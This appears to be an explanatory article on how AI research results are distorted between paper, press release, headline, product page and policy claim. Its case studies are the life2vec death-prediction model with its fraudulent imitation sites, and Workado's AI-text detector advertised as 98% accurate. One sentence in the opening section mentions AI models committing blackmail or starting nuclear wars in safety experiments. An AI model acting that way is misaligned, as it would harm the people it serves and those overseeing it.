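# How AI research is misrepresented in products, headlines and policy claims

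## From a research result to a public claim

Most people learn about research on artificial intelligence (AI) second-hand, from press officers, company staff, journalists, advertisers and officials. These people shorten the findings, and some of the details they leave out matter. For example, the researchers may have tested an old model, or the score may have come from a test that looks nothing like the setting where a buyer will use the product.

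The *source result* is what the original paper, report or test measured, under the conditions it states. A *public claim* is a statement about that result in an advertisement, headline, post, testimony or policy document. The result's *scope* is the set of models, people, texts, tasks and dates it applies to. Someone can turn a sound source result into a false public claim without changing any numbers, just by widening the scope.

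People make public claims about AI research for different reasons. Companies make product claims to sell something. Fake "AI death calculators" exploited the reputation of a Danish model of life events, and a student's thesis became a detector of AI-written text advertised as 98% accurate. Headlines and social media posts are written to get attention. Their writers have claimed that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail, that using AI damages the brain, that a literature search was a mathematical breakthrough, and that AI models commit blackmail or start nuclear wars. The blackmail and nuclear wars took place in safety experiments. Writers have also used two measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to argue opposite things about AI progress. Policy claims are made to influence lawmakers or regulators, as when governments heard that researchers had solved the "black box" problem,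 the difficulty of knowing how an AI model arrives at its outputs.

### The usual route

Anyone testing a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has to choose the exact model and version, the wording of the questions, whether the model may search the web or use other software, and whether it works through intermediate steps before answering (its "reasoning" mode). Any of these choices can change the score. The score can also differ between a model and a system, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a combination of one or more models with other components, such as a chat interface. Most people use systems.

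Many such tests are *benchmarks*, which give different AI systems the same fixed set of tasks so that people can compare their scores. The systems of most interest are usually built on *frontier models*, the most capable AI models available at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no threshold of size or computing power for frontier AI and treats its boundary as moving with the technology. A frontier model in a 2024 paper may therefore be outdated by the time a journalist finds the paper.

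The researchers' own paper is normally the fullest account of a result that outsiders get, but it often leaves out information they need. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which gathered 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models, found that nearly all of them lacked the information needed to rerun the test, with the widest gaps in what developers report about their own models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, found that only 18.4% of the full texts gave an explicit date of testing. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends "dated grammar" for claims about what AI can currently do, which in effect means writing "this model failed in March" instead of "AI fails".

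An AI paper often first appears as a *preprint*, which its authors make public before peer review, the check by other experts that most journals and conferences require. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that preprint sites do only basic screening, such as for plagiarism or offensive content, and typically post a paper within a few days. Nine of the 15 academics interviewed for the study regarded preprinting as a norm in computing. The study also cites an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints eventually appear in a peer-reviewed venue, so a preprint is not necessarily a weak paper. But the press can cover one before any reviewer has read it.

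Companies also report results in system cards and blog posts. A *system card* is a developer's published report on a model's tests and known risks, so the company selling the model also writes the report. Companies announce many results in blog posts too. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) examined one public ranking for SWE-Bench, a benchmark in which AI systems repair software, and counted 38 entries with an accompanying blog post and 40 with a scientific article or preprint.

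The first serious loss of detail happens in the abstract, the summary at the head of a paper, which the researchers write themselves. Gringras and Salahshoor sketch a hypothetical case in which a team tests GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, on clinical diagnosis, without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract reads "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" (an LLM is a large language model). A news article changes this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor reading both reasonably concludes that language models cannot do the job. Nobody lied, but the abstract left out the qualifier that would have prevented the mistake before any journalist saw the work. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their audit draw conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about specific models.

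A university press officer then writes a press release, or a company's communications staff write an equivalent announcement. Many reporters work from this version, and it rarely has caveats, at least in the British health research that Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined in *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. Researchers can usually proofread it, but errors can still reach the news. *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020), a study of how researchers in human-computer interaction deal with the press, describes a university news page that wrongly named the US Department of Defense as a project's funder. The university retracted the error and told a reporter, on the record, that it was wrong. The reporter used it anyway, and it stayed in the international news for days.

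The reporter who writes a story may not write its headline. At NPR, the American public radio network, the reporter and editor settle the headline together, whereas many newspapers have traditionally left it to a central copy desk, according to Castillo (2025), in *The anatomy of an NPR headline*. A headline usually has room for only one idea, so the conditions of the experiment appear in the body of the story, if at all. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, concludes that AI coverage tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value, though most of the studies behind that conclusion predate the boom in generative AI.

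On social media, anyone can write the next version of a claim, including the researcher, a company executive, or a stranger with a screenshot of a chart. These posts often keep only a number and a few words. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) found more distortion in tweets than in science news in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*.

On a product page, a marketing team may keep the score and leave out the test it came from. In a policy document, a lobbyist, adviser or civil servant may reduce the whole study to one sentence and a citation. The cited work has often not been peer-reviewed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 sets of proposed US rules and official requests for information about AI, and found that the research cited in them was split nearly evenly between preprints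 and peer-reviewed articles. Many claims also skip steps, since a company can put the result of its own test on its product page with no reviewer or journalist involved.

### Simplification and misstatement

It is reasonable to shorten a research result for a headline, which has no room for a methods section. A reader who wants to know roughly what happened does not need one. In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) advises language-technology researchers to tolerate some shorthand when they talk to the public, but to explain words that are likely to mislead. One such word is "predict", which researchers have used for decades to describe sorting texts into categories, even when the task doesn't involve the future. A lay reader may take it to imply thought or understanding.

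A usable test of a simplified claim is whether someone acting on it would be misled about what the researchers measured, on whom, with which system, or how certain the result is. "A small AI model did badly at diagnosis when it could not search the web" passes this test, though it omits most of the details of the hypothetical study above. "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" would mislead a hospital deciding whether to buy a current product, because the hospital would mistake a result about a different system for a result about that product.

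Wührl and colleagues give an example from health research that contains different errors. The paper reported a correlation between fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight and the adolescents' dieting and unhealthy weight control. The public version said that talking to kids about their weight could cause eating disorders. It changed fathers to parents in general, adolescents to kids, and a correlation to a possible cause. Even with the word "could", the claim would give a parent the wrong idea of what the researchers found and in whom. Wührl and colleagues also rate how sensational the wording is. This is not part of the test, because a sensational headline misstates nothing if readers end up with the right idea.

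American consumer law makes a similar distinction. The Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, on a point likely to affect that consumer's choices. Its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) does not list intent as an element. The FTC judges a claim by its likely effect on the people the seller targets, so a sentence that would be fair to doctors may be deceptive to the terminally ill. It warns that accurate text may not remedy a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. It also accepts that not every omission deceives. These principles apply well to claims about research, even though a newspaper story or testimony to a parliament is not an advertisement. Gringras and Salahshoor use "misrepresentation" in much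 the same way, to mean a mismatch between claim and scope, with no suggestion of bad faith.

Some cases will remain arguable. For example, a headline might report a finding correctly but omit that the study was small. Whether it misleads readers depends on how certain the wording sounds and what they are likely to do with the information.

### What "90% accurate" can mean

Numbers need particular care because a figure can be repeated accurately at every step from research result to public claim and still change its meaning. Suppose a company builds a program that flags forged invoices and tests it on 100 invoices, 50 forged and 50 genuine. This is a *balanced test set*, which has equal numbers of each outcome, however common each is in practice. The program flags 45 of the forged invoices and mistakenly flags 5 of the genuine ones.

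*Accuracy* is the share of all classifications that are correct. The program classified 90 of 100 invoices correctly, 45 forged and 45 genuine, so its accuracy is 90%. *Recall* is the share of target cases that a system finds. The program found 45 of the 50 forgeries, so its recall is also 90%.

Now an office buys the program. Only 10 of the office's 100 invoices are forgeries. That 10% is the *base rate*, meaning how common the thing being detected is among the cases the tool checks. If the program works just as well as before, it catches 9 of the 10 forgeries and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 genuine invoices.

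| | Balanced test (50 forged, 50 genuine) | Office (10 forged, 90 genuine) |
|---|---|---|
| Forged invoices flagged | 45 | 9 |
| Genuine invoices flagged | 5 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 50% |

Accuracy and recall are unchanged, yet half of the suppliers the office now suspects have done nothing wrong. With a base rate of 1%, only about one flag in twelve would be right. So "90% accurate" is true of the program but misleads a buyer who takes it to mean that a flagged invoice is 90% likely to be a forgery. The share of flags that are right is called precision, and a buyer cannot work it out from accuracy alone.

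A program can have high accuracy without detecting anything. In the same office, a program that never flags an invoice is right about all 90 genuine ones, so it is also 90% accurate, but its recall is zero. In an example from Google's online machine learning course, the target makes up 1% of cases, so always answering "no" is 99% accurate. The course recommends against relying on accuracy for such imbalanced data. On a balanced set, a program that never flags anything would score only 50%, which is one good reason for researchers to use balanced sets. But the score can mislead people if it is quoted without a description of the set.

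### Errors in both directions

Claims about AI can understate what it can do as well as exaggerate it, although people usually complain about the exaggeration, or hype. For example, "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" may be an understatement even if the experiment behind it was competent, because the experiment may not have used the best model available. The median paper in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit tested models weaker than the best one publicly available at the time. They add that a stronger model might have failed too, and that only a new test could settle the question.

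*Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) found that journalists tend to play down the certainty of findings in papers' abstracts and to overstate findings from the sections where researchers discuss their study's limitations.

Critics of AI can overstate the same abilities that its salespeople do. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) discusses "criti-hype", criticism that focuses on the harms of systems that work too well and overlooks how often real systems fail at basic tasks. The same claim can also overstate the research and understate the danger, as when someone announces too early that researchers have solved a safety problem.

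## A Danish life-event model and the fake "AI death calculators"

Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) and several other institutions built life2vec, an AI model that finds patterns in the course of people's lives. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) describe the model and test its predictions in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*. Nature Computational Science published the paper online on 18 December 2023, ahead of its January issue. Within three days, news sites were calling life2vec an "AI death calculator" and people unconnected to the research were setting up websites in its name. Those websites did not have the model, which could not have told visitors when they would die anyway.

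### Lives written as sentences

Denmark keeps detailed registers of its roughly six million residents. The researchers took records of work and income from one register and hospital contacts from another, covering 2008 to 2015. They turned each record into a short "sentence" in an artificial language of 2,043 words. Each word stands for something like a job type, a diagnosis, a town or one of 100 income levels. In one of the paper's invented examples, a man called Francisco earns 20,000 kroner as a castle guard in Elsinore. A person's sentences, in date order, form a "life-sequence".

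The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, on these sequences. They hid some of the words and had the model predict them from the rest, and they swapped some events around so that it would also learn about order. The model had no definitions of the words. During training, it assigned each word a position in a mathematical space, and words with similar roles in people's lives ended up close together. For example, the 100 income levels lined up from lowest to highest, and stomach cancer was near lung cancer.

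This map of life events is what the researchers cared about most. They reasoned in their FAQ (Social Complexity Lab, 2023) that if the model predicts very different things well, such as death and personality, it must have picked up real patterns, so the map is worth studying. "The tragedy is that nobody understood what was great about the paper," Sune Lehmann, the DTU professor who led the work, later wrote in his lecture slides, *life2vec*.

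*LifeSentence* (2026), in which other researchers present a newer model of the same kind, describes the life2vec result modestly, as a demonstration that sequences of events carry some information about mortality and other outcomes.

### What the 78.8% measured

The researchers tested whether the model could predict, from people's records up to the end of 2015, who would die in the next four years. They used people aged 35 to 65, because few people of that age die and it is hard to predict which ones will. They scored the model on 100,000 people whose records were not used in training. For each person, the model computed the probability of dying within the four years, not a date of death or a lifespan, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as a prediction that the person would die.

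Most press coverage quoted an accuracy of 78% or 78.8%. The paper's main text uses a different score, and the 78.8% comes from the supporting tables. The preprint, *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023), lists it under "Accuracy", but the notes on the model describe it as a "corrected balanced accuracy", which is not the same as ordinary accuracy.

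The correction deals with people who emigrated or disappeared before the end of 2020. The researchers didn't know whether these people had died, so they adjusted the scores to allow for some unrecorded deaths.

According to the FAQ, more than 95% of the people in this age group survived the four years, so a program that always predicted survival would easily beat 78.8% on ordinary accuracy. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives deaths and survivals equal weight, as if the test had contained 50,000 of each. It is the average of recall and *specificity*, the share of survivors the model correctly predicted would survive.

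By this measure life2vec did well, scoring 78.8% against 55.5% for a simple model that used only age and sex. But an older type of neural network, trained on the same life-sequences, scored 77.8%. The paper's claim that life2vec beat its rivals by 11% refers to its main score, a correlation between predictions and outcomes, on which life2vec got 0.41 and the older network 0.37. Communications of the ACM's *LLMs As 'Crystal Ball'?* put the 78.8% and the 11% in the same sentence, as if both were about accuracy, which makes life2vec's lead in accuracy look much bigger than it was.

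### What a prediction of death would mean

As with the forged invoices, the 78.8% is not the chance that a flagged person will die. How far apart the two numbers are depends on the base rate, and the example below rests on two assumptions:

- 3% of people aged 35 to 65 die within four years. The FAQ gives only an upper limit, of just under 5%.
- Recall and specificity are both 78.8%. The researchers published the average of the two, and many other pairs of numbers have the same average.

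For 1,000 people, this gives:

| | Die within four years | Survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts death | 24 | 206 | 230 |
| Model predicts survival | 6 | 764 | 770 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The model predicts that about 230 people will die, and roughly one in ten of them (about 24) do. Its predictions are correct for 788 people in all. Guessing that everyone would live, without knowing anything about them, would be correct for 970.

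Life2vec's predictions of death were probably correct more than one time in ten. The preprint also reports an F1-score, which combines recall and precision, of 0.443. Combined with the balanced accuracy, this implies that between 28% and 36% of the predicted deaths in the researchers' test were correct. Since fewer than 5% of the group died, this requires specificity above 78.8% and recall below it. The second assumption therefore understates life2vec's precision, and the table is more useful for showing the effect of base rates than for estimating that precision. Even at 36%, most of the people the model predicted would die were alive four years later.

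The model's probabilities also need careful interpretation, because the researchers trained it on roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivals. A probability of 50% from life2vec therefore does not mean that a real person has an even chance of dying. The model was also worse at identifying deaths late in the four-year period than early ones, so it is a poor basis for forecasting someone's death decades ahead. And some deaths have no warning signs in the records. The researchers looked at five people who died although the model had ranked them among the least likely to die, and two had died in accidents.

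Outside experts were cautious about the figure. In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, Christina Silcox, a digital health researcher at Duke University, said, "I would not quit my job and go to the Bahamas based on this." Michael Ludkovski, a statistician who works on actuarial science, said the results were hard to interpret, partly because actuaries give people risk scores instead of sorting them into dead and not dead. The article explained the base-rate problem but added that life2vec did significantly better than guessing that everyone survives. It did not mention that this holds for balanced accuracy but not for ordinary accuracy.

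### How a four-year test became a date of death

Some of the confusion began with the researchers and their university. The paper's abstract accurately refers to "early mortality", but the introduction names "time of death" as one of the two things the model predicts. DTU's press release, *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives* (Brixen, 2023), came out on the same day as the paper and said that such models can "even estimate the time of death". The release gave the actual question, "death within four years", further down, but a hurried reporter could easily have stopped at the first paragraph.

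The choice of topic helped as well, because a death predictor is a much more tempting product for scammers than an income predictor would have been. Lehmann told Communications of the ACM that he chose death because he wanted something that would "capture people's attention", and that he might have picked income had he known how widely the story would spread. The FAQ's reason is that many people, including insurers, have worked on predicting death, so there were plenty of methods to compare the model with. The two reasons are compatible, and the second is a good one, since beating established methods on a well-studied problem is more convincing than doing well on a problem nobody else has tried.

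The stronger claims were circulating by 21 December, when Asthana (2023) reported in *AI death calculator accurately predicts when you'll die* that the tool "eerily predicts precise demise". Lehmann said a similar phrase in a general-interest newspaper, "eerily exact accuracy", had started "a loop of sensationalist garbage".

As the story spread, writers added new errors to the old one:

- SiliconANGLE's *Danish researchers create an LLM that will predict when someone might die* (2023), published on 25 December, said that the model could predict the time of death with 78% accuracy and that the researchers had studied people with health insurance. The data came from national registers. The reporter may have misunderstood a remark about insurers' interest in the subject.
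- The Jerusalem Post's *AI 'death calculator' can predict when you die* described a chatbot that claims to predict the date of a person's death from "just four data points". life2vec is not a chatbot, and it works from years of records.
- eWeek, a technology news site, wrote that life-expectancy apps are largely based on the Danish study. The researchers had never released anything for an app to use.

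The eWeek article cited a content analyst at Weam, a company that sells AI services, as its authority for the claim that life2vec can predict lifespan with 78% accuracy. Weam had made the same claim on its blog in December 2023, where Ronik (2023), in *This AI Death Calculator Can Predict Your Death with 78% Accuracy*, described a tool for "predicting the lifespan of individuals". A reader who looked for a second source might therefore have found the same company again.

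The wrong description also reached a resource meant for policymakers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry, OECD's *What is Life2vec?*, describes the model as an AI death calculator that predicts with 78% accuracy when a person might die. It adds that the model can determine how much money the person will have at that point, although the paper's tests were about death, personality and emigration. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view, but the label does not identify which parts of the entry are wrong. The stated reason for listing life2vec is that a highly accurate death predictor had caused concern online, so the monitor recorded a reaction to the misreporting as an AI incident.

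### The imitation sites and apps

The first known imitation site was online before most of these articles. Black Dot Research's fact-check *Can a new AI accurately predict human deaths?* (28 December 2023) examined the source code of a site using the life2vec name and dated the site to 20 December, two days after the paper. An article on Yahoo Finance had promoted the site, which invited visitors to enter personal information and try the calculator for free. When the fact-checkers tried it, the site redirected them to an unrelated adult chatbot. They suspected the site was meant to advertise the chatbot or collect people's details.

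Someone registered a second web address containing the model's name on 21 December. On the same day, Dataconomy published *How to use Life2vec AI death calculator* (2023). The article acknowledged that nobody could use the tool, under a heading that told readers not to ask how "because you can't yet". But people who run imitation sites want to reach those who search for instructions, and "yet" suggested that a public version was coming. In their notes on the model, the researchers exclude public release from its intended uses.

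The researchers had posted a warning by 24 December, when the surviving copy of the FAQ was last edited. They said that they had no connection to the life2vec accounts on social media and that at least one website was fraudulent. To the question of whether the algorithm could predict a person's day of death or age at death, they answered "No!" and explained how they had arrived at 78.8%. Their response was clear and came less than a week after publication, but the headlines and imitations had already been circulating for several days.

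Black Dot Research was less clear in its fact-check. It noted that the model was not public and that a result for a group does not carry over to individuals, yet it rated the claim that AI can accurately predict human deaths "somewhat true", largely because of the 78% figure. It mentioned that half the people in the test group had died, but not that in real life more than 95% of people like them would have survived. This omission makes the rating look more reasonable than it is.

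The imitations continued into 2024. An Agence France-Presse report carried by ScienceAlert described fraudulent sites that offered life-expectancy predictions, often in exchange for personal data. Government Technology's *Does AI know when you will die?* reported that a number of fakes had appeared and that people were falling for them, though it also called life2vec a chatbot. The news site Knewz made a worse mistake in its own warning. It reported that the developers were alerting people to fraudulent websites, then quoted a "Life2Vec website" that called its own calculator "highly credible". The researchers never offered a calculator, so the quotation almost certainly came from one of the imitations.

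At least one of the fake calculators was still online in January 2026, when the security company Gridinsoft (2026) checked the web address registered on 21 December 2023 and found a site advertising an "AI death calculator". Seven other security firms had flagged it, mostly for phishing or as malicious. Several well-known services, including Google's, rated it clean, so a visitor who relied on browser warnings might not have seen one.

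Other products sell the same idea without borrowing the name. Downs (2025), in *The Death Clock App Uses AI to Predict When You'll Die*, tried an app that asks 29 questions about habits and family history and then gives an exact date of death, in her case Tuesday, 17 October 2062. The app offers the date for free and charges $40 a year for a plan to live longer. Its makers cite US government data and more than 1,200 longevity studies and do not claim to use life2vec, so it is wrong to call the app a copy. But an exact date is far more precise than anything the Danish researchers tested. The company's founder describes the predictions as "directionally accurate", which seems to mean that the date may well be wrong but healthier habits will move it in the right direction.

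### Whether withholding the model helped

The researchers kept both the model and the data at Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, where nobody can reach them over the internet. They did this because the records are sensitive and models of this kind can leak parts of their training data. The rules on the data also forbid using the model to profile people or make automated decisions about them. The FAQ says that nobody should ever use the work for insurance, and Tina Eliassi-Rad, a co-author, said in the Santa Fe Institute's *Predicting human lives via sequences of life events* that such tools should not be used to make predictions about real people.

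This prevented misuse of the model itself, since no insurer could run its customers through life2vec and no app could include it. It did not stop the imitations, because scammers needed only the name and the headlines.

Even if life2vec had been public, people would have had difficulty exposing the fakes by comparing answers. The model needs years of a person's work and hospital records in Danish administrative codes, which a visitor who types an age and a job into a web form cannot supply. Few of the people who fell for the fakes would have been able to run the real model or interpret a four-year probability.

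Because the model was withheld from the public, any public tool that claims to be life2vec is fake. This warning was more useful to the public than access to the model would have been. Weam's blog post included the warning in a note just below its own false claim about predicting lifespans.

At the time of the Agence France-Presse report, scientists outside the team could not use the model, so they could not test it on other populations or measure how often its predictions of death came true. The team said that it was looking for a safe way to share the model and had not yet studied how well the results would carry over to other countries. Until someone studies this, the 78.8% figure applies only to Danes aged 35 to 65 in the four years from 2016.

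## A student thesis sold as a 98% accurate AI-text detector

Workado, an Arizona company then called Content at Scale, built its AI Content Detector using a research model that two Norwegian students had put online for anyone to use. The company advertised the detector as 98.3% accurate, a figure that came from tests on research abstracts. But it promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy, and the model had done much worse in the students' own tests on non-academic text.

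The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made these allegations in its *Complaint* against Workado. The company settled in 2025 without admitting or denying them, so no court has ruled on them.

### A classifier for research abstracts

Nicolai Thorer Sivesind and Andreas Bentzen Winje built the model for a bachelor's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They started from RoBERTa, a small language model, and trained it further on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. This made it a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, here human-written and AI-written text.

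In *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, Sivesind and Winje (2023) report that the detector had 98.2% accuracy and 99.7% recall on abstracts it had not seen before, so it missed almost none of those written by ChatGPT. Their *model card*, a short public description of a model and its test results, covers 12 detectors and labels these scores "in-domain", meaning that the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts.

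Workado's detector had been online since at least November 2022. It presumably ran on a different model at first, since the edit history of the students' model page, andreas122001's *roberta-academic-detector* (2023), begins on 7 May 2023. By October 2023 the company was announcing an upgrade on its website with "higher levels of accuracy (98.3%)". Anyone could check a limited amount of text for free, and from September 2023 to August 2024 the company also sold unlimited use for $49 a month.

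In its advertisements, the company dropped the restriction to abstracts and promised 98.3% accuracy on "your content". It named GPT-4, Claude and Bard as well as ChatGPT, although the students had used only ChatGPT. It also said the detector was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia. Sivesind and Winje had trained some of their other detectors on Wikipedia introductions, so the company may have confused two models on the same card. But none of their 12 detectors was trained on blog posts.

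The product also coloured each sentence red, orange or green according to how robotic it sounded. The students' published scores are for abstracts, so they give little idea of how well the model judges a single sentence. According to the FTC, the company ran no tests of its own for these new uses. On its website, the company presented false alarms as a strength, boasting that the detector "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

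### Why the score did not carry over

A classifier like this learns from labelled examples, without a definition of AI writing. In training, a computer gives it an abstract, compares its answer with the correct label and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error. After thousands of adjustments, the model relies on whatever best separates ChatGPT's abstracts from those written by scientists. Some of these clues may be habits that ChatGPT has whatever it writes, while others may exist only in abstracts. Suppose ChatGPT often opens abstracts with the phrase "a novel framework", while scientists more often open with the problem they worked on. The phrase would then be a good clue, and nothing in the training data would show that it works only for abstracts.

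An AI-written advertisement for running shoes is unlikely to describe a novel framework. If the model depended mostly on clues like that, it will label the advertisement "human", because it has only two possible answers. Text from Claude or GPT-4 can cause the same error, because those systems may not share ChatGPT's writing patterns. Testing the model on more ChatGPT abstracts won't reveal the weakness, because all the clues still work there.

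Researchers have found the same problem in other detectors of this type. In *WaveDetect* (2026), detectors based on RoBERTa did no better than chance on many unfamiliar subjects, probably because they had overfitted to the vocabulary of their training texts. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that strong scores on familiar text do not guarantee reliable results on other text.

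Detectors can also mistake human writing for AI text. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained a detector that did very well on text similar to its training data, then tested it on new subjects. It labelled most of the human writing as machine-generated, often with near certainty. Training on more sources did not fully solve the problem. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a good score on abstracts whether a detector will miss AI-written advertisements or flag human-written ones.

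### The students' results outside academia

The students had also tested their model on non-academic text and published the results online. According to the FTC, the model's best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-written text.

The FTC does not give the model's specificity (the share of human texts it correctly classified as human), but this can be estimated. If the test set was balanced and both figures come from the same run, 74.5% is the average of recall (53.2%) and specificity, so specificity must be about 96%. This estimate could be wrong, because the FTC describes 74.5% as the students' "best result" and the 53.2% may come from another run. The model card gives only in-domain scores for this detector, so it can't be used to check the estimate. The same calculation is safer for abstracts, where the precision on the card (96.8%)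 is what a balanced test would produce.

| | Research abstracts | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 74.5% at best |
| AI text detected (recall) | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| Human text classified correctly (inferred) | about 97% | about 96% |

If the estimate is right, the model classified human writing about as accurately outside academia as within it, but outside academia it missed nearly half of the AI writing. Many of Workado's customers were marketers checking whether their own AI-written copy sounded human, so the detector would often have labelled that copy as human.

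Suppose an editor uses the detector to screen 1,000 submissions, of which 100 are AI-written. On the estimated figures, it would catch 53 of the AI-written submissions and wrongly flag 38 of the 900 human-written ones, so about four in ten flags would be wrong.

### How the regulator changed the number

The FTC's April 2025 press release announcing the case also misstated the students' result. Citing the complaint, the FTC said that "independent testing" had found an "accuracy rate" of just 53% on general-purpose content, but the complaint gives 53.2% as the recall and 74.5% as the accuracy. The students who built the model had also done the testing. They were independent of Workado, but a reader might easily imagine an outside laboratory examining the product.

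In the same FTC release, Chris Mufarrige, director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The complaint limits this comparison to users who want to know whether their own AI-written marketing copy would be detected. The comparison is fair for them, since 53.2% is barely above half. But a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of all human writers, while the students' model probably flagged about one in 25.

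A few days later, the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described the result more carefully, as around 53% accuracy on "non-academic AI-generated text". The press release's version spread more widely. National Law Review repeated its accuracy rate and wrote that the FTC "found" it, although the agency had only alleged it. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, wrote that the tool's accuracy outside academic contexts "dropped to approximately 53%". CyberScoop, a technology news site, was still quoting the coin-toss comparison when it covered the final order.

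Workado's advertisements were still misleading, because 74.5% is also far below 98.3%. But the press release misleads people about the kind of mistake the detector made. Someone who believes it would expect the detector to be as unreliable on human writing as on AI writing, and might dismiss a flag that was more likely right than wrong.

### The settlement and its limits

The commissioners approved the settlement provisionally in April 2025 and finally in August, by three votes to none. By then the advertisements had been gone for more than a year and the paid subscription for about a year. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August, allows Workado to make claims about how well its products detect AI content only if the claims are not misleading and the company already has reliable evidence for them. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088.

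The company must keep its test data, the number of texts of each type in the test, and any documents explaining why the test suits the way people will use the product. These rules address the original mistake well, because a company would soon notice the problem if it tried to explain why testing only on research abstracts suits a marketing tool. But the company keeps these records for the FTC, and customers do not get to see them.

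The order doesn't require Workado to pay a fine or refund customers. It covers only products for detecting AI content, not Workado's claims about its other products. The company must email its subscribers, but the required message says only that it lacked proof for the 98% claim. The message omits the 74.5% and 53.2% figures and the fact that the model was trained on abstracts, and it ends with the hope that customers will use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing". Workado doesn't have to notify people who used the free version or people whose writing the tool flagged.

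The FTC's analysis for the public also listed a requirement that is missing from the order, that Workado post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The FTC's proposed *Decision and Order* (2025) refers to a provision on public statements but does not contain one, and the final version has the same gap. This looks like a remnant of an earlier draft. Anyone who relied on the analysis would have thought the settlement was stronger than it was.

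Two organisations commented on the proposal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) asked for independent testing before the company made any further marketing claims, arguing that ordinary customers cannot test such claims themselves. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also asked for outside testing, and for the company to publish the detector's effectiveness on its website. The FTC rejected both organisations' requests, replying that the evidence rule was enough and that the evidence could include independent tests. The company can therefore choose the test, at least until the FTC asks for the records.

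Another company had faced such charges before Workado. EPIC cites a 2023 settlement with CRI Genetics, a DNA-testing firm that the FTC and California's attorney general had accused of making false claims about its algorithm, including its accuracy. In guidance published in 2021 and February 2023, the FTC had also told companies not to exaggerate what their algorithms could do. Workado began charging for its detector seven months after the 2023 guidance.

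### How well other detectors work

The Workado case shows how one student model performed on unfamiliar text. The leading commercial detectors do much better, at least at not flagging human writing as AI-generated. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them on 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and on matching passages by four AI models. The texts ranged from novels to restaurant reviews.

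Pangram, the best of the three, wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the human passages in every genre. GPTZero and OriginalityAI stayed below 2.5%. An older open-source detector, also based on RoBERTa but trained on the output of GPT-2, flagged 31% to 78%, depending on the genre. For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off score that worked best on these same texts, so a school using one fixed setting might get worse results.

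Later tests also found few false alarms on purely human text:

- In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts in a sample. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.
- Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written research abstracts in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026).
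- *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that frontier models, which nobody had trained specially as detectors, almost never accused human writers either, though they made more such errors on newer texts. One of them cost $27 per 1,000 documents, against $376 for Pangram.

AI text is harder to detect when the AI has rewritten existing text instead of writing from scratch. In the test with 5,000 abstracts, the share of AI-rewritten abstracts that Pangram labelled as fully human ranged from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. The share also depended heavily on which version of a language model did the rewriting, so an unchanged detector can become less effective as people switch to newer models.

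A detector's success against one "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, is a poor guide to its success against another. Pangram did well against a humanizer called StealthGPT in Jabarian and Imas's test. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero both missed more than 96% of AI rewrites after humanizing.

Lightly edited text is a separate problem, because people disagree about whether a detector should flag it. The same study used an AI to lightly edit abstracts from 2013 to 2015, years before ChatGPT. Neither detector flagged any of the originals, but after editing, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. A teacher who bans all use of AI might consider these flags correct, while a student who had only asked a chatbot to tidy the grammar would consider them false accusations.

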